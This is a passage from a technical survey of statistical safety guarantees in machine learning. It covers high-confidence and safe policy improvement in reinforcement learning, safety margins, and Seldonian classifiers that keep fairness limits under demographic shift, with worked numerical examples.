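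For now, EASA's approach keeps machine learning out of the functions where these calculations would be hardest to support. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the agency will at first reject applications that use machine learning in components at the two most critical levels of development assurance. In the runway example, the limit for failures with catastrophic effects is $10^{-9}$ per approach. A developer would need about three billion independent approaches without such a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that limit.

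## High-confidence policy improvement: a user-set minimum and error rate

Pai could derive the braking aid's minimum from the failure rates that aviation permits. Most fields have no such rates, so whoever deploys a system must choose the minimum requirement and the permitted error rate. One algorithm takes both numbers as inputs and returns nothing if it can't meet them. It is designed for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions.

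A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*. A website's policy might show returning visitors a travel advertisement with probability 0.7 and a shoe advertisement with probability 0.3. Each run of the task, such as one customer's visits, produces a *trajectory*, the record of states, actions and rewards. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Returns here are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's performance, written $\rho(\pi)$, is its expected return.

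A company with a lot of data from its current policy can use that data to look for a better policy. But most learning algorithms give no assurance that the policy they produce will work well, and trying it out can be expensive or dangerous.

### The definition

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) call a learning algorithm safe if

$$\Pr\big(\text{it returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } \rho(\pi) < \rho_-\big) \le \delta.$$

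The user chooses $\rho_-$, the lowest acceptable performance, and $\delta$, the permitted error rate. The algorithm may return "No Solution Found", in which case the user keeps the old policy. An algorithm that always returned this would be safe but would never improve the policy.

The limit $\delta$ applies to all runs of the algorithm, including those that return nothing, so the share of bad policies among those released can be much higher than $\delta$. Suppose a company runs the algorithm on 1,000 problems and the candidate policy is below the minimum in 900 of them. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to 45 of these may pass. If all 45 do, and half of the 100 good candidates also pass, 45 of the 95 released policies are bad.

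### From old data to a release decision

The algorithm uses one fifth of the trajectories to find a single candidate and reserves the other four fifths for the safety test. During the search, it predicts the lower bound each policy would get in the test. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those predicted to pass. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

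With few trajectories, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the small set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. In an equal mixture, an action that the old policy took with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

The candidate has never run, so the algorithm must estimate its return from trajectories that other policies produced. It does this by *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to trajectories that the candidate would have produced more often. The weight of a trajectory $\tau$ with actions $a_t$ in states $s_t$ is

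$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The probability of a trajectory depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responds to them. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel, and $w(\tau)$ equals the ratio $P_{\text{new}}(\tau)/P_{\text{old}}(\tau)$. The average weighted return is therefore correct:

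$$\sum_\tau P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_{\text{new}}(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \rho(\pi_{\text{new}}).$$

This calculation needs no model of the environment. If the old policy never took some action that the new one would take, the estimate will be too low on average, which errs on the safe side.

Importance weighting works poorly on long tasks. If the old policy chose between two ads with equal probability and the new one chooses the first with probability 0.8, each showing of the first ad multiplies the weight by 1.6 and each showing of the second multiplies it by 0.4. After ten showings of the first ad, the weight is about 110, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate.

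The algorithm then uses the reserved trajectories to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho_-$ and returns "No Solution Found" otherwise.

Using the same data for the search and the test would invalidate the guarantee, because each extra candidate adds another chance that a bad policy passes by luck, as with the braking aid's test images. If 100 bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. Reserving data for one test of one candidate keeps the error rate at $\delta$.

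The guarantee also weakens if a company repeats the procedure to keep improving its policy. Over $k$ rounds, the chance of releasing at least one bad policy can reach $k\delta$, so at $\delta = 0.05$ the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues also reused old test data in later rounds. This breaks the strict guarantee, because earlier test results influence which policies are tested later. They argue that the effect is small and worth accepting for the larger test sets.

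### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing the bound. The first is a concentration inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that also takes account of how much the returns vary. It cuts off weighted returns above a chosen ceiling, which can only lower the estimate. If all $n$ weighted returns lie between 0 and 1 and the ceiling is 1, the bound is

$$\bar{X} - \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

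where $\bar X$ is their mean and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation. The inequality holds for any distribution of returns, but it is very cautious.

The second method, Student's *t*-test, treats the mean as normally distributed and gives the bound $\bar X - t\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $t$ is about 1.65 for $\delta = 0.05$ and a large sample. The third, a form of bootstrap, draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and uses the spread of their means to compute the bound. Either method can exceed the permitted error rate, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses one of them "semi-safe".

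They tested all three methods on artificial data with occasional very large values, which importance weighting tends to produce. They ran 100,000 trials at each sample size, with a permitted error rate of 5%. The *t*-test was too cautious on small samples, but its error rate approached 5% on larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% throughout. The concentration inequality never made an error, but it is so cautious that it rejects many good policies that a less cautious test would accept.

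### Three experiments

The algorithm's first task was a four-by-four grid, where an agent walks between opposite corners and loses a point for each step. The second was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The third was choosing advertisements for visitors to a website, using data from a Fortune 20 company. In each case, $\rho_-$ was the estimated performance of the initial policy and $\delta$ was 0.05.

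In a single round of policy improvement on Mountain Car, the concentration inequality never allowed a change with 50 trajectories, but it led to improvements with 900, or with 400 when the search was restricted to mixtures. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. Repeated rounds used data more efficiently because each better policy generated trajectories that were more informative about the next. After 200 trajectories, repeated rounds reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86 with the two less cautious bounds, compared with about 0.6 for a single round. The bootstrap could guarantee an improvement with as few as 50 trajectories.

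The algorithm approved no bad policies in the grid or advertising tasks, and fewer than 0.6% in Mountain Car. The advertising result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only ten trials. Even if one trial in 20 included an error, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no errors in ten trials.

### Adding a margin for drift

Suppose a candidate's returns in the safety test all lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With 400 test trajectories, the *t*-test gives a lower bound of $0.80 - 1.65 \times 0.2/\sqrt{400}$, or about 0.784. If the minimum is 0.78, the candidate passes.

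The concentration inequality would give a bound of 0.751 on the same data, so the candidate would fail and would need nearly 1,500 trajectories to pass. The table shows both bounds for larger test sets with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Test trajectories | Bound from *t*-test | Bound from concentration inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
| 1,600 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| 10,000 | 0.797 | 0.794 |
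| 40,000 | 0.798 | 0.797 |

These bounds cover only sampling error. The guarantee assumes that the environment's responses and rewards have not changed since the data were collected. Thomas and colleagues warn that without this assumption the guarantee is only approximate, and note that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily because users' behaviour changes.

A user who expects performance to fall by 0.02 after release can add that amount to the minimum and set $\rho_-$ to 0.80. The candidate now fails. Both columns of the table approach 0.80 without reaching it, and if the candidate's true mean is 0.80, it would pass the *t*-test at $\delta = 0.05$ only about one time in 20, however many trajectories the user collected. The user would then need a better policy, and one with a true mean of 0.82 and the same standard deviation would pass about 90% of the time with 860 test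 trajectories.

The user has to guess the 0.02, because the algorithm cannot calculate it. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) replaces this guess with a forecast. Its method uses importance weighting to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, fits a trend to the estimates, and extends the trend into the future. The candidate replaces the existing policy only if the lower bound on its forecast performance exceeds the upper bound on the existing policy's forecast performance.

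This works only if performance changes smoothly and the policy's own actions don't cause the change. A robot's battery wearing out may qualify, but damage to the robot doesn't. Even a small change in the environment can cause a large drop in performance. Chandak and colleagues derive a limit on the drop, and in some environments the drop reaches that limit. If each reward is at most 1 and counts for 5% less with every step of delay, the largest possible return before rescaling is 20. Under their formula, shifting the probabilities of what happens after each action by a total of 0.01 could change performance by as much as 3.8, because the effects accumulate over the whole run.

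### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian framework, a general form of the split-data test, to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. People compare pairs of responses and say which is more helpful and which more harmful. One model learns from these judgements to score helpfulness, and another to score harm. Training maximises helpfulness under a pessimistic limit on harm, to make the language model more likely to pass the safety test. The test then uses reserved prompts to check whether the upper confidence bound on average harm is below the user's threshold $\tau$. In experiments, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

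A user who considers an average harm score of 0 acceptable can add a safety margin by lowering the limit $\tau$ to, say, −0.5. But it isn't clear what 0 or −0.5 means, because the harm model learns only from comparisons. Adding the same constant to all its scores would change which language models pass, yet the scores would fit the comparisons equally well. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, also pushed the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, which helps to fix the zero point, but Chittepu and colleagues left this step out. A user would therefore need to look at responses with known scores before choosing $\tau$. A limit on the average also allows a few very harmful responses if the rest are mild.

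### Comparing with an existing policy

A hospital may not know what return to demand, but it does have a current way of treating patients. *Safe policy improvement* sets the minimum relative to this existing policy, the *baseline* $\pi_b$. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, state the requirement as

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

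Here $\zeta$ is the loss the user will tolerate, so the new policy may be somewhat worse than the old one. If a company updates its policy ten times, tolerates a loss of 0.01 each time, and uses the latest policy as the next baseline, performance could fall by 0.10 without any update breaking the rule.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* by Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) uses the same letter, $\zeta$, with the opposite meaning, as a guaranteed improvement over the baseline. A user who wants room for a drop after deployment needs a guaranteed improvement, since a tolerated loss lowers the minimum instead of raising it.

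Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline that is guaranteed in every environment consistent with the data. Suppose there are two such environments. One action beats the baseline by 1 in the first and ties with it in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but choosing each half the time guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5. Finding this policy is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so Petrik and colleagues use an approximation.

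They also criticise tests that compare the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, as Chandak and colleagues' later test does. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.03, the new policy would have to measure at least 0.06 better than the baseline, and the baseline would fail if tested against itself. Comparing both policies in the same possible environment requires a smaller margin, because whatever makes the environment worse than expected often affects both.

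### How much data the guarantee needs

A common method, known as SPIBB, changes the baseline only where there are enough data. It counts how often each action occurs in each state. If an action occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the baseline did. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded action looks best in a model of the environment estimated from the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is then at most

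$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible expected return, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward. Halving the tolerated loss requires four times as many examples of each action.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, applied this to Wet Chicken, a small test problem with 25 states and five actions in which a boater tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 with $\delta = 0.05$, $N_\wedge$ would have to be 1,832,114, and the method would need far more than ten million observations to change the baseline policy. Even then, the guarantee would be worth little, because the baseline scored 29.5 and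 the new policy could score as low as 21.5, barely better than the 20.7 from choosing actions at random. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the method for performance alone, they set $N_\wedge$ to 7.

They also found that the Soft-SPIBB methods, published as provably safe, had no valid proof. These methods allow small changes to the policy where data are scarce and larger ones where data are plentiful. The 2019 proof assumed that uncertainty can't grow too quickly from one step to the next. The expected uncertainty about the next state and action had to be less than $1/\gamma$ times the uncertainty about the current ones.

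In a simple counterexample, the only action from the starting state leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability. If the data contain $N$ visits to the start, each end state gets about $N/n$. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it is about $\sqrt n$ times larger at the end states. The assumption fails whenever $\sqrt n > 1/\gamma$, so two end states are enough for any $\gamma$ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also tested randomly generated problems that the earlier work had used as a benchmark, and found no case with $\gamma$ above 0.6 in which the assumption held throughout.

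The repaired method also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's. This version has a valid proof, but the original did slightly better in the experiments, and another variant without a proof did best of all the SPIBB methods. Without a valid proof, a user of the original method who chose $\delta = 0.05$ had no grounds for believing that the error rate was at most 5%, even though the missing proof didn't make the method dangerous on these problems.

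### Needing less data or fewer assumptions

Most methods of this kind require the exact probabilities with which the baseline acts, and a hospital can't supply these for its doctors. Simão and colleagues show that one can estimate them from the data if one allows a larger loss. With 25 states, five actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ and 10,000 trajectories, their formula adds about 5.6 to the allowed loss $\zeta$ if the extra error probability is 2%, which is a large increase given that the largest possible return is 20.

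*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by recommending a change only where an action occurs often in the data and appears at least as good as current practice. Everywhere else, it leaves the decision to the doctor. The method's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of states grows, and it proposes few enough changes for a clinician to review.

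Knowledge of the environment can also replace data. If a robot slips with the same probability on every icy square, data from one square help estimate that probability for all the others. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools such data and rules out actions that can't be optimal. This reduced the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude. The method still assumes that the user has correctly identified which probabilities are equal.

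All these guarantees are relative to a baseline, so a new policy can satisfy them and still be dangerous if the baseline was. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add an absolute limit. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are goals, and which transitions between states are possible. The method uses the data to calculate a range for the probability of each transition. It then blocks an action if, under the worst-case probabilities in those ranges, even the best policy would afterwards be too unlikely to reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. On four test problems, this usually prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. But the limit applies only to the risk from the current state onwards, so a series of acceptable risks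 could add up to more than the user intended.

The theory has mostly covered problems with a limited number of states and a fixed dataset. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends it to neural networks that keep learning as they act. The paper shows that performance improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy. On 57 Atari games, its algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods, including the widely used PPO.

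### Counting the mistakes an agent can afford

A policy that passes a test before release may still reach situations where one mistake can cause a large loss. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that a human supervisor could watch while an agent runs. It estimates how many random actions the agent could take from the current moment before the loss is likely to exceed a tolerance $\zeta$. The paper calls this number a safety margin, but it is a number of actions rather than an amount of performance.

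*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* by Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) gives the full method. The *criticality* of time $t$ for $n$ actions is the expected loss from acting at random for $n$ steps and then returning to the policy:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}[\text{return under the policy}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{return with } n \text{ random actions from } t].$$

The margin at time $t$ is the largest $n$ for which $c(t,n')$ is at most $\zeta$ for every $n'$ up to $n$. In the video game Pong, the margin is large while the ball is far away and small when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

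Measuring criticality takes many simulated runs, which is too slow for live use. Grushin and colleagues therefore relate it to the gap between the agent's own ratings of the best and worst available actions, which the agent can compute immediately. They measured both quantities at one moment in each of 1,000 games and found, for each size of gap, a level of criticality that 95% of similar moments don't exceed. A supervisor's software can use a table of these results to look up the margin for the current gap and the chosen $\zeta$. In held-out data, criticality stayed at or below these levels in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions.

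In Beamrider, a shooting game, the margins shrank before the agent lost its ship:

| Learning method | Tolerance $\zeta$ | Average margin | Margin one step before losing the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.72 | 2.00 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 3.09 | 0.53 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 9.20 | 2.48 |

For the A3C agent, 47% of losses came when the gap was among the largest 5%. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent about half of the losses. For the APE-X agent, the figure was only 22%. The 47% and 22% figures describe the last step before each loss, when a person would have almost no time to react. No human supervisor took part in the experiment.

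The tolerance applies to an average loss. Pong awards one point at a time, so a margin with $\zeta = 0.5$ could allow a 50% chance of losing a point. Random actions are also mild mistakes, since some will happen to be right. An agent that consistently chose the worst action could exceed the tolerance much sooner.

The definition is also weak when the policy is at fault. If an agent's policy is leading to disaster, random actions may do no worse, so the true criticality is low and the true margin is large. The lookup table often gives a small margin anyway, because the agent has learned that its choices matter a lot in similar situations. These small margins helped in Beamrider, but they depend on the agent having met similar situations in training. Grushin and colleagues do not establish how accurate the margins remain when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world.

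## Seldonian classifiers: fairness limits that must survive a change of population

High-confidence policy improvement sets a minimum for one quantity, the expected return. A user may care about something the return doesn't measure, such as whether a classifier makes more mistakes about women than about men. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to any behaviour the user can measure, in classification and regression as well as reinforcement learning. The paper calls such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

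### Writing the limit as a function

The user describes the unwanted behaviour with a function $g$, which assigns a number to every possible model $\theta$. A model is acceptable if $g(\theta) \le 0$. The user also chooses the permitted error rate $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the model that algorithm $a$ produces from data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

As in policy improvement, the algorithm may return "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable.

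Any tolerance goes inside $g$. Suppose a bank's classifier flags loan applicants who are likely to default. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants it flags among those who would have repaid. If the bank will accept a difference of at most one percentage point between men and women, it can write

$$g(\theta) = \big|\text{FPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{women}}\big| - 0.01.$$

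With rates of 10% and 10.4%, $g$ is −0.006 and the classifier is acceptable. The limit of 0.01 is for actual use, so a bank that wants a safety margin can replace it with a smaller number, such as 0.005.

To pass the safety test, a model needs an upper confidence bound on $g$ of at most zero. When $g$ combines several rates, the algorithm can compute a confidence interval for each rate and find the largest value of $g$ that the intervals allow. *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021) describes this method. If the measured rates are 10% and 10.4% and each could be off by a point, the true difference could be 2.4 points, so the classifier fails. Tight tolerances therefore need a lot of data. To confirm a difference of at most one point at $\delta = 0.05$, the bank would need about 18,000 applicants of each sex who would have repaid, even if both measured rates were exactly 10%.

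The usual alternative is to add a penalty for unwanted behaviour to the training objective. The user must then find the right penalty size, which takes knowledge of the field or further data analysis. Thomas and colleagues wanted the algorithm's designer to do the statistical work, so that a doctor or a bank manager would only have to specify $g$ and $\delta$. They acknowledge that the framework can't prevent behaviour the user never considered.

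### Predicting grades and adjusting insulin

The first experiments used the records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. Each algorithm used nine entrance exam scores to predict a student's average grade over the first three semesters. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Thomas and colleagues required the average prediction errors for men and women to be within 0.05 of each other, with about 95% probability. Both versions of their algorithm stayed within that limit.

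They also trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and 250 trials. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, and they did so without a significant loss of accuracy.

In another experiment, an algorithm adjusted the insulin doses that a person with type 1 diabetes takes before meals. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to coma or death. Here $g$ compared the amount of low blood sugar under the new and old dosing policies. In 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm chose the policy with the best estimated performance,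 however uncertain the estimate was. It often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

### When the mix of groups changes

These guarantees cover only cases from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 4% in group A and 12% in group B, and the user's limit on the overall error rate is 7%. If group B makes up a share $q$ of the population, the overall error rate is

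$$0.04\,(1-q) + 0.12\,q = 0.04 + 0.08\,q.$$

When group B makes up 20% of the population, the overall error rate is 5.6%, and the classifier is acceptable. If group B's share rises above 37.5%, the error rate exceeds the 7% limit, even though the classifier's accuracy within each group hasn't changed.

The formula also gives the safety margin. If the user expects group B's share to rise from 20% to at most 30%, the error rate will rise by at most $0.08 \times 0.10$, or 0.8 percentage points, so today's error rate must be at most 6.2%. As with the pneumonia detector, knowing what kind of shift to expect allows a much smaller margin than the total variation distance would. The margin also depends on the model. A classifier with a 5.6% error rate in both groups would need no margin for this shift. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon,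 2026) uses the same relation to define fairness. It shows that a classifier gives positive predictions equally often in two groups if and only if its overall rate of positive predictions stays constant as the groups' shares change.

A change in the distribution of one characteristic, such as age, can also make a classifier unfair with respect to another, such as sex. Suppose the bank's false positive rate is 10% for men of all ages, 8% for women under 60 and 20% for older women. If 20% of the women who would repay are 60 or over, the overall rate for women is 10.4%, within one percentage point of the rate for men. The classifier looks fair because its low rate for younger women offsets its high rate for older women. If the older women's share rises above 25%, the difference between women and men exceeds one point.

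### Shifty

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, built an algorithm called Shifty to keep fairness limits valid when the population changes. The user names a characteristic whose distribution may change, such as age, and gives each group's new share or a range for it. Shifty needs no data from the new population. It assumes that everything else stays the same within each group, including how people's features relate to the correct answers.

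Shifty uses half the data to find a candidate model and half to test it. In the test, it weights each person by how much more or less common their group will be in the new population. If group B's share rises from 20% to 30%, its members get a weight of 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, and group A's get 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. If the model's error rate is 4% for group A and 12% for group B, the weighted error rate is $0.875 \times 0.8 \times 0.04 + 1.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.064$, which is the rate to expect in the new population.

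When a rate covers only some people, such as applicants who would have repaid, the weights must use each group's share of those people. Shifty calculates these shares from the training data and the population shares the user provides.

Let $H_i$ be 1 if the model makes the relevant kind of mistake on person $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi_i$ be that person's weight. With $N$ people in the test, the upper bound on the new rate is

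$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i H_i + t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted results and $t$ comes from Student's *t*-test, as in policy improvement. If the user has given a range of shares, Shifty searches it for the mix with the highest bound and releases the model only if that bound is within the limit. The guarantee is approximate, because the *t*-test is approximate and the numerical search could miss the worst mix.

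A wider range requires more data. The table uses the 7% limit, with $\delta = 0.05$ and measured error rates of exactly 4% and 12%.

| Highest share of group B in the range | Overall error at that share | People needed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 5.6% | 730 |
| 25% | 6.0% | 1,700 |
| 30% | 6.4% | 5,600 |
| 35% | 6.8% | 61,000 |
| 40% | 7.2% | No number is enough |

Most of the increase comes from the shrinking gap between the worst error rate and the limit. The larger weights on group B also make the estimate noisier.

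### How well Shifty worked

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two datasets, with five definitions of fairness and $\delta = 0.05$. One definition required one group's rate of positive predictions to be at least 0.8 times the other's, the same convention that Varshney turned into a 5/4 limit on harm. On data from the 1994 US census, classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and had to be fair to Black and white people after one sex's share fell from 32% to 15%. On the Brazilian student data, classifiers had to be fair to men and women after one racial group's share rose from 0.6% to 30%.

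When the new shares were known, Shifty's failure rate never exceeded 5%. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn (which was designed for a different kind of shift) often produced unfair models, with exceptions such as Fairlearn consistently meeting one of the fairness definitions on the census data. Giguere also found that the guarantees of ordinary Seldonian algorithms failed on the student data after the racial mix changed.

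In other experiments, Shifty received only a range for each group's share of the population. The researchers then searched those ranges for the mix that made each finished model most unfair, and Shifty's guarantees still held. But they created all the shifts by resampling the same records in new proportions, so nothing changed within any group. The experiments therefore show that Shifty works when its assumption of no change within groups is true, but they don't test whether that assumption holds in practice.

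Shifty usually returned a model, except on the student data under three definitions that limit differences in error rates between the sexes. In those cases it tended to return "No Solution Found", and all the other methods produced unfair models more than 5% of the time. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to strict tolerances. The size of the shift probably contributed too, since a group that grows from 0.6% to 30% of the population gets a weight of about 50. The whole dataset had only about 260 students in that group, so a few of them could decide the result.

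The evidence is mixed on whether protection against shift reduces accuracy. The 2022 paper reports little or no loss with enough data, but Giguere had found that the protection caused some loss and often required more data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they couldn't confirm that it came without a loss of accuracy. They point out that Shifty and the methods it was compared with used different types of classifier and training procedures, which makes a difference in accuracy hard to interpret.

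### Effects of the classifier's own predictions

A classifier's predictions can also change people's circumstances. If a bank refuses a loan because a classifier predicts default, the refusal may affect the applicant's savings for years, and equal error rates don't measure that effect. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, call such effects *repercussions* and present THEIA, a Seldonian algorithm that limits them.

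THEIA needs records from an earlier classifier. Each record contains a person's features $X$, the correct answer, the earlier classifier's prediction $\hat Y$ and a measured repercussion $R$, where lower values are better. If $\beta$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities with which the old and new classifiers make that prediction, THEIA estimates the new classifier's repercussion as

$$\hat R = \frac{\pi(X,\hat Y)}{\beta(X,\hat Y)}\,R.$$

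This is importance weighting again, and it works better here than in long tasks because each person gets only one prediction. But it only works if the old classifier made some of its predictions at random. If a bank always refused applicants under 25, it can't learn from its records how a loan would have affected them.

The user sets a limit $\tau$ on the average repercussion, either for everyone or for a particular group, so that $g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \tau$. THEIA then tests a candidate on reserved data in the usual way. Unlike earlier methods, it doesn't need a theory of how loans affect savings.

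In one experiment, classifiers predicted whether young people leaving US foster care would have a full-time job. Such predictions might influence who gets financial aid. The personal records were real, but Weber and colleagues generated the repercussions with a formula:

$$R = -\big(\alpha \hat Y + (1-\alpha)\,Z\big).$$

Here $\hat Y$ is 1 if the classifier predicts a job, and $Z$ is a random number whose distribution depends on the person's race. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how much the prediction matters. The limit for each racial group was the average repercussion under the old classifier.

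With this formula, the average of $Z$ is the same under both classifiers, so it cancels, and $g$ equals the old classifier's rate of predicting a job minus the new one's, multiplied by $\alpha$. A new classifier therefore meets the limits whenever it predicts a job at least as often as the old one did in each racial group. A classifier that predicts a job for everybody would meet them, which is one reason a limit on repercussions needs a minimum accuracy alongside it. Weber and colleagues set that minimum at 75%.

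In 500 trials with a permitted error rate of 10% for each limit, every model that THEIA returned met both limits. With an eighth of the available data, it returned a model about 90% of the time. It returned models less often when $\alpha$ was small, because the effect of the predictions was then hard to distinguish from noise. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and an ordinary Seldonian algorithm didn't reliably meet both limits, but they were enforcing standard definitions of fairness and had no information about repercussions. The comparison therefore shows that ordinary fairness limits don't control repercussions, but not that THEIA is better at the same task.

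A second experiment used the financial records of 250,000 loan applicants. This time the relation between predictions and repercussions changed after the old classifier had produced its data, and THEIA's models still met the limits. But the proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the relation stays the same. Weber and colleagues leave changing relations to future work. A user who expects repercussions to get worse after release would have to choose a margin and lower $\tau$ by that amount.

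### Declaring a range that nobody knows

Shifty's guarantee depends on a forecast of each group's share of the population after deployment, and users may have no good way to make one. Giguere and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the new shares are outside the declared range. Their own experiments show how easily this can happen. In the census experiments, the declared range for one sex was 16.2% to 66.1%, but that group's share fell to 15% in the experiments with known shares. In the student data, the largest racial group fell to 60%, while its declared range began at 61%. The researchers chose the ranges only for illustration, but a user who relied on them would have had no guarantee for either shift.

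However, an ordinary Seldonian guarantee also depends on a forecast that the shares won't change at all. Shifty lets the user assume only that the shares will stay within a range, which the user must declare. A regulator can compare that range with census figures or past admissions, and the user can check it after release by counting the members of each group. If the range ended at 30% and group B's share reaches 31%, the guarantee no longer holds, but the user can retest the classifier before the share reaches 37.5%.

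Writing the range down doesn't ensure that the user chooses it honestly. A company that gets "No Solution Found" with an upper end of 30% could try 25%, then 22%, and so on until a model passes. The company should therefore fix the range before the test, just as the developers of IDx-DR fixed their minimums before the trial.

A user with no forecast can declare that any mix is possible. The worst mix for the overall error rate is then a population made up entirely of the group with the highest error rate, so every group has to meet the 7% limit separately. The example classifier would fail because its error rate in group B is 12%. The developer would have to make it more accurate for group B instead of relying on that group to remain small.

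The assumption that nothing changes within a group is harder to defend. If a recession raised the error rate in group B from 12% to 20%, the overall error rate would reach 7.2% even if each group's share of the population stayed the same. Allowing for a range of shares wouldn't protect against this, and counting group members wouldn't reveal it. Real populations do differ within groups. When Taturyan and colleagues trained classifiers on data from California and applied them to 11 other US states, the change between states didn't exactly match a change in racial shares alone.

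Giguere also developed Seldonian algorithms for more general shifts. Their guarantees held in experiments on the student data, though the algorithms were again somewhat less accurate and needed more data. But the user must state how far the whole distribution of cases may move, which is much harder to check against public records than a group's share of the population.

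## Stability: how large a shift a margin can absorb

Users who can't forecast how much a population will change can usually still say what error rate or cost would be unacceptable. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's *stability* as the size of the smallest distribution shift that would raise the average cost to that limit. Stability therefore measures how much the mix of cases has to change to use up the safety margin.

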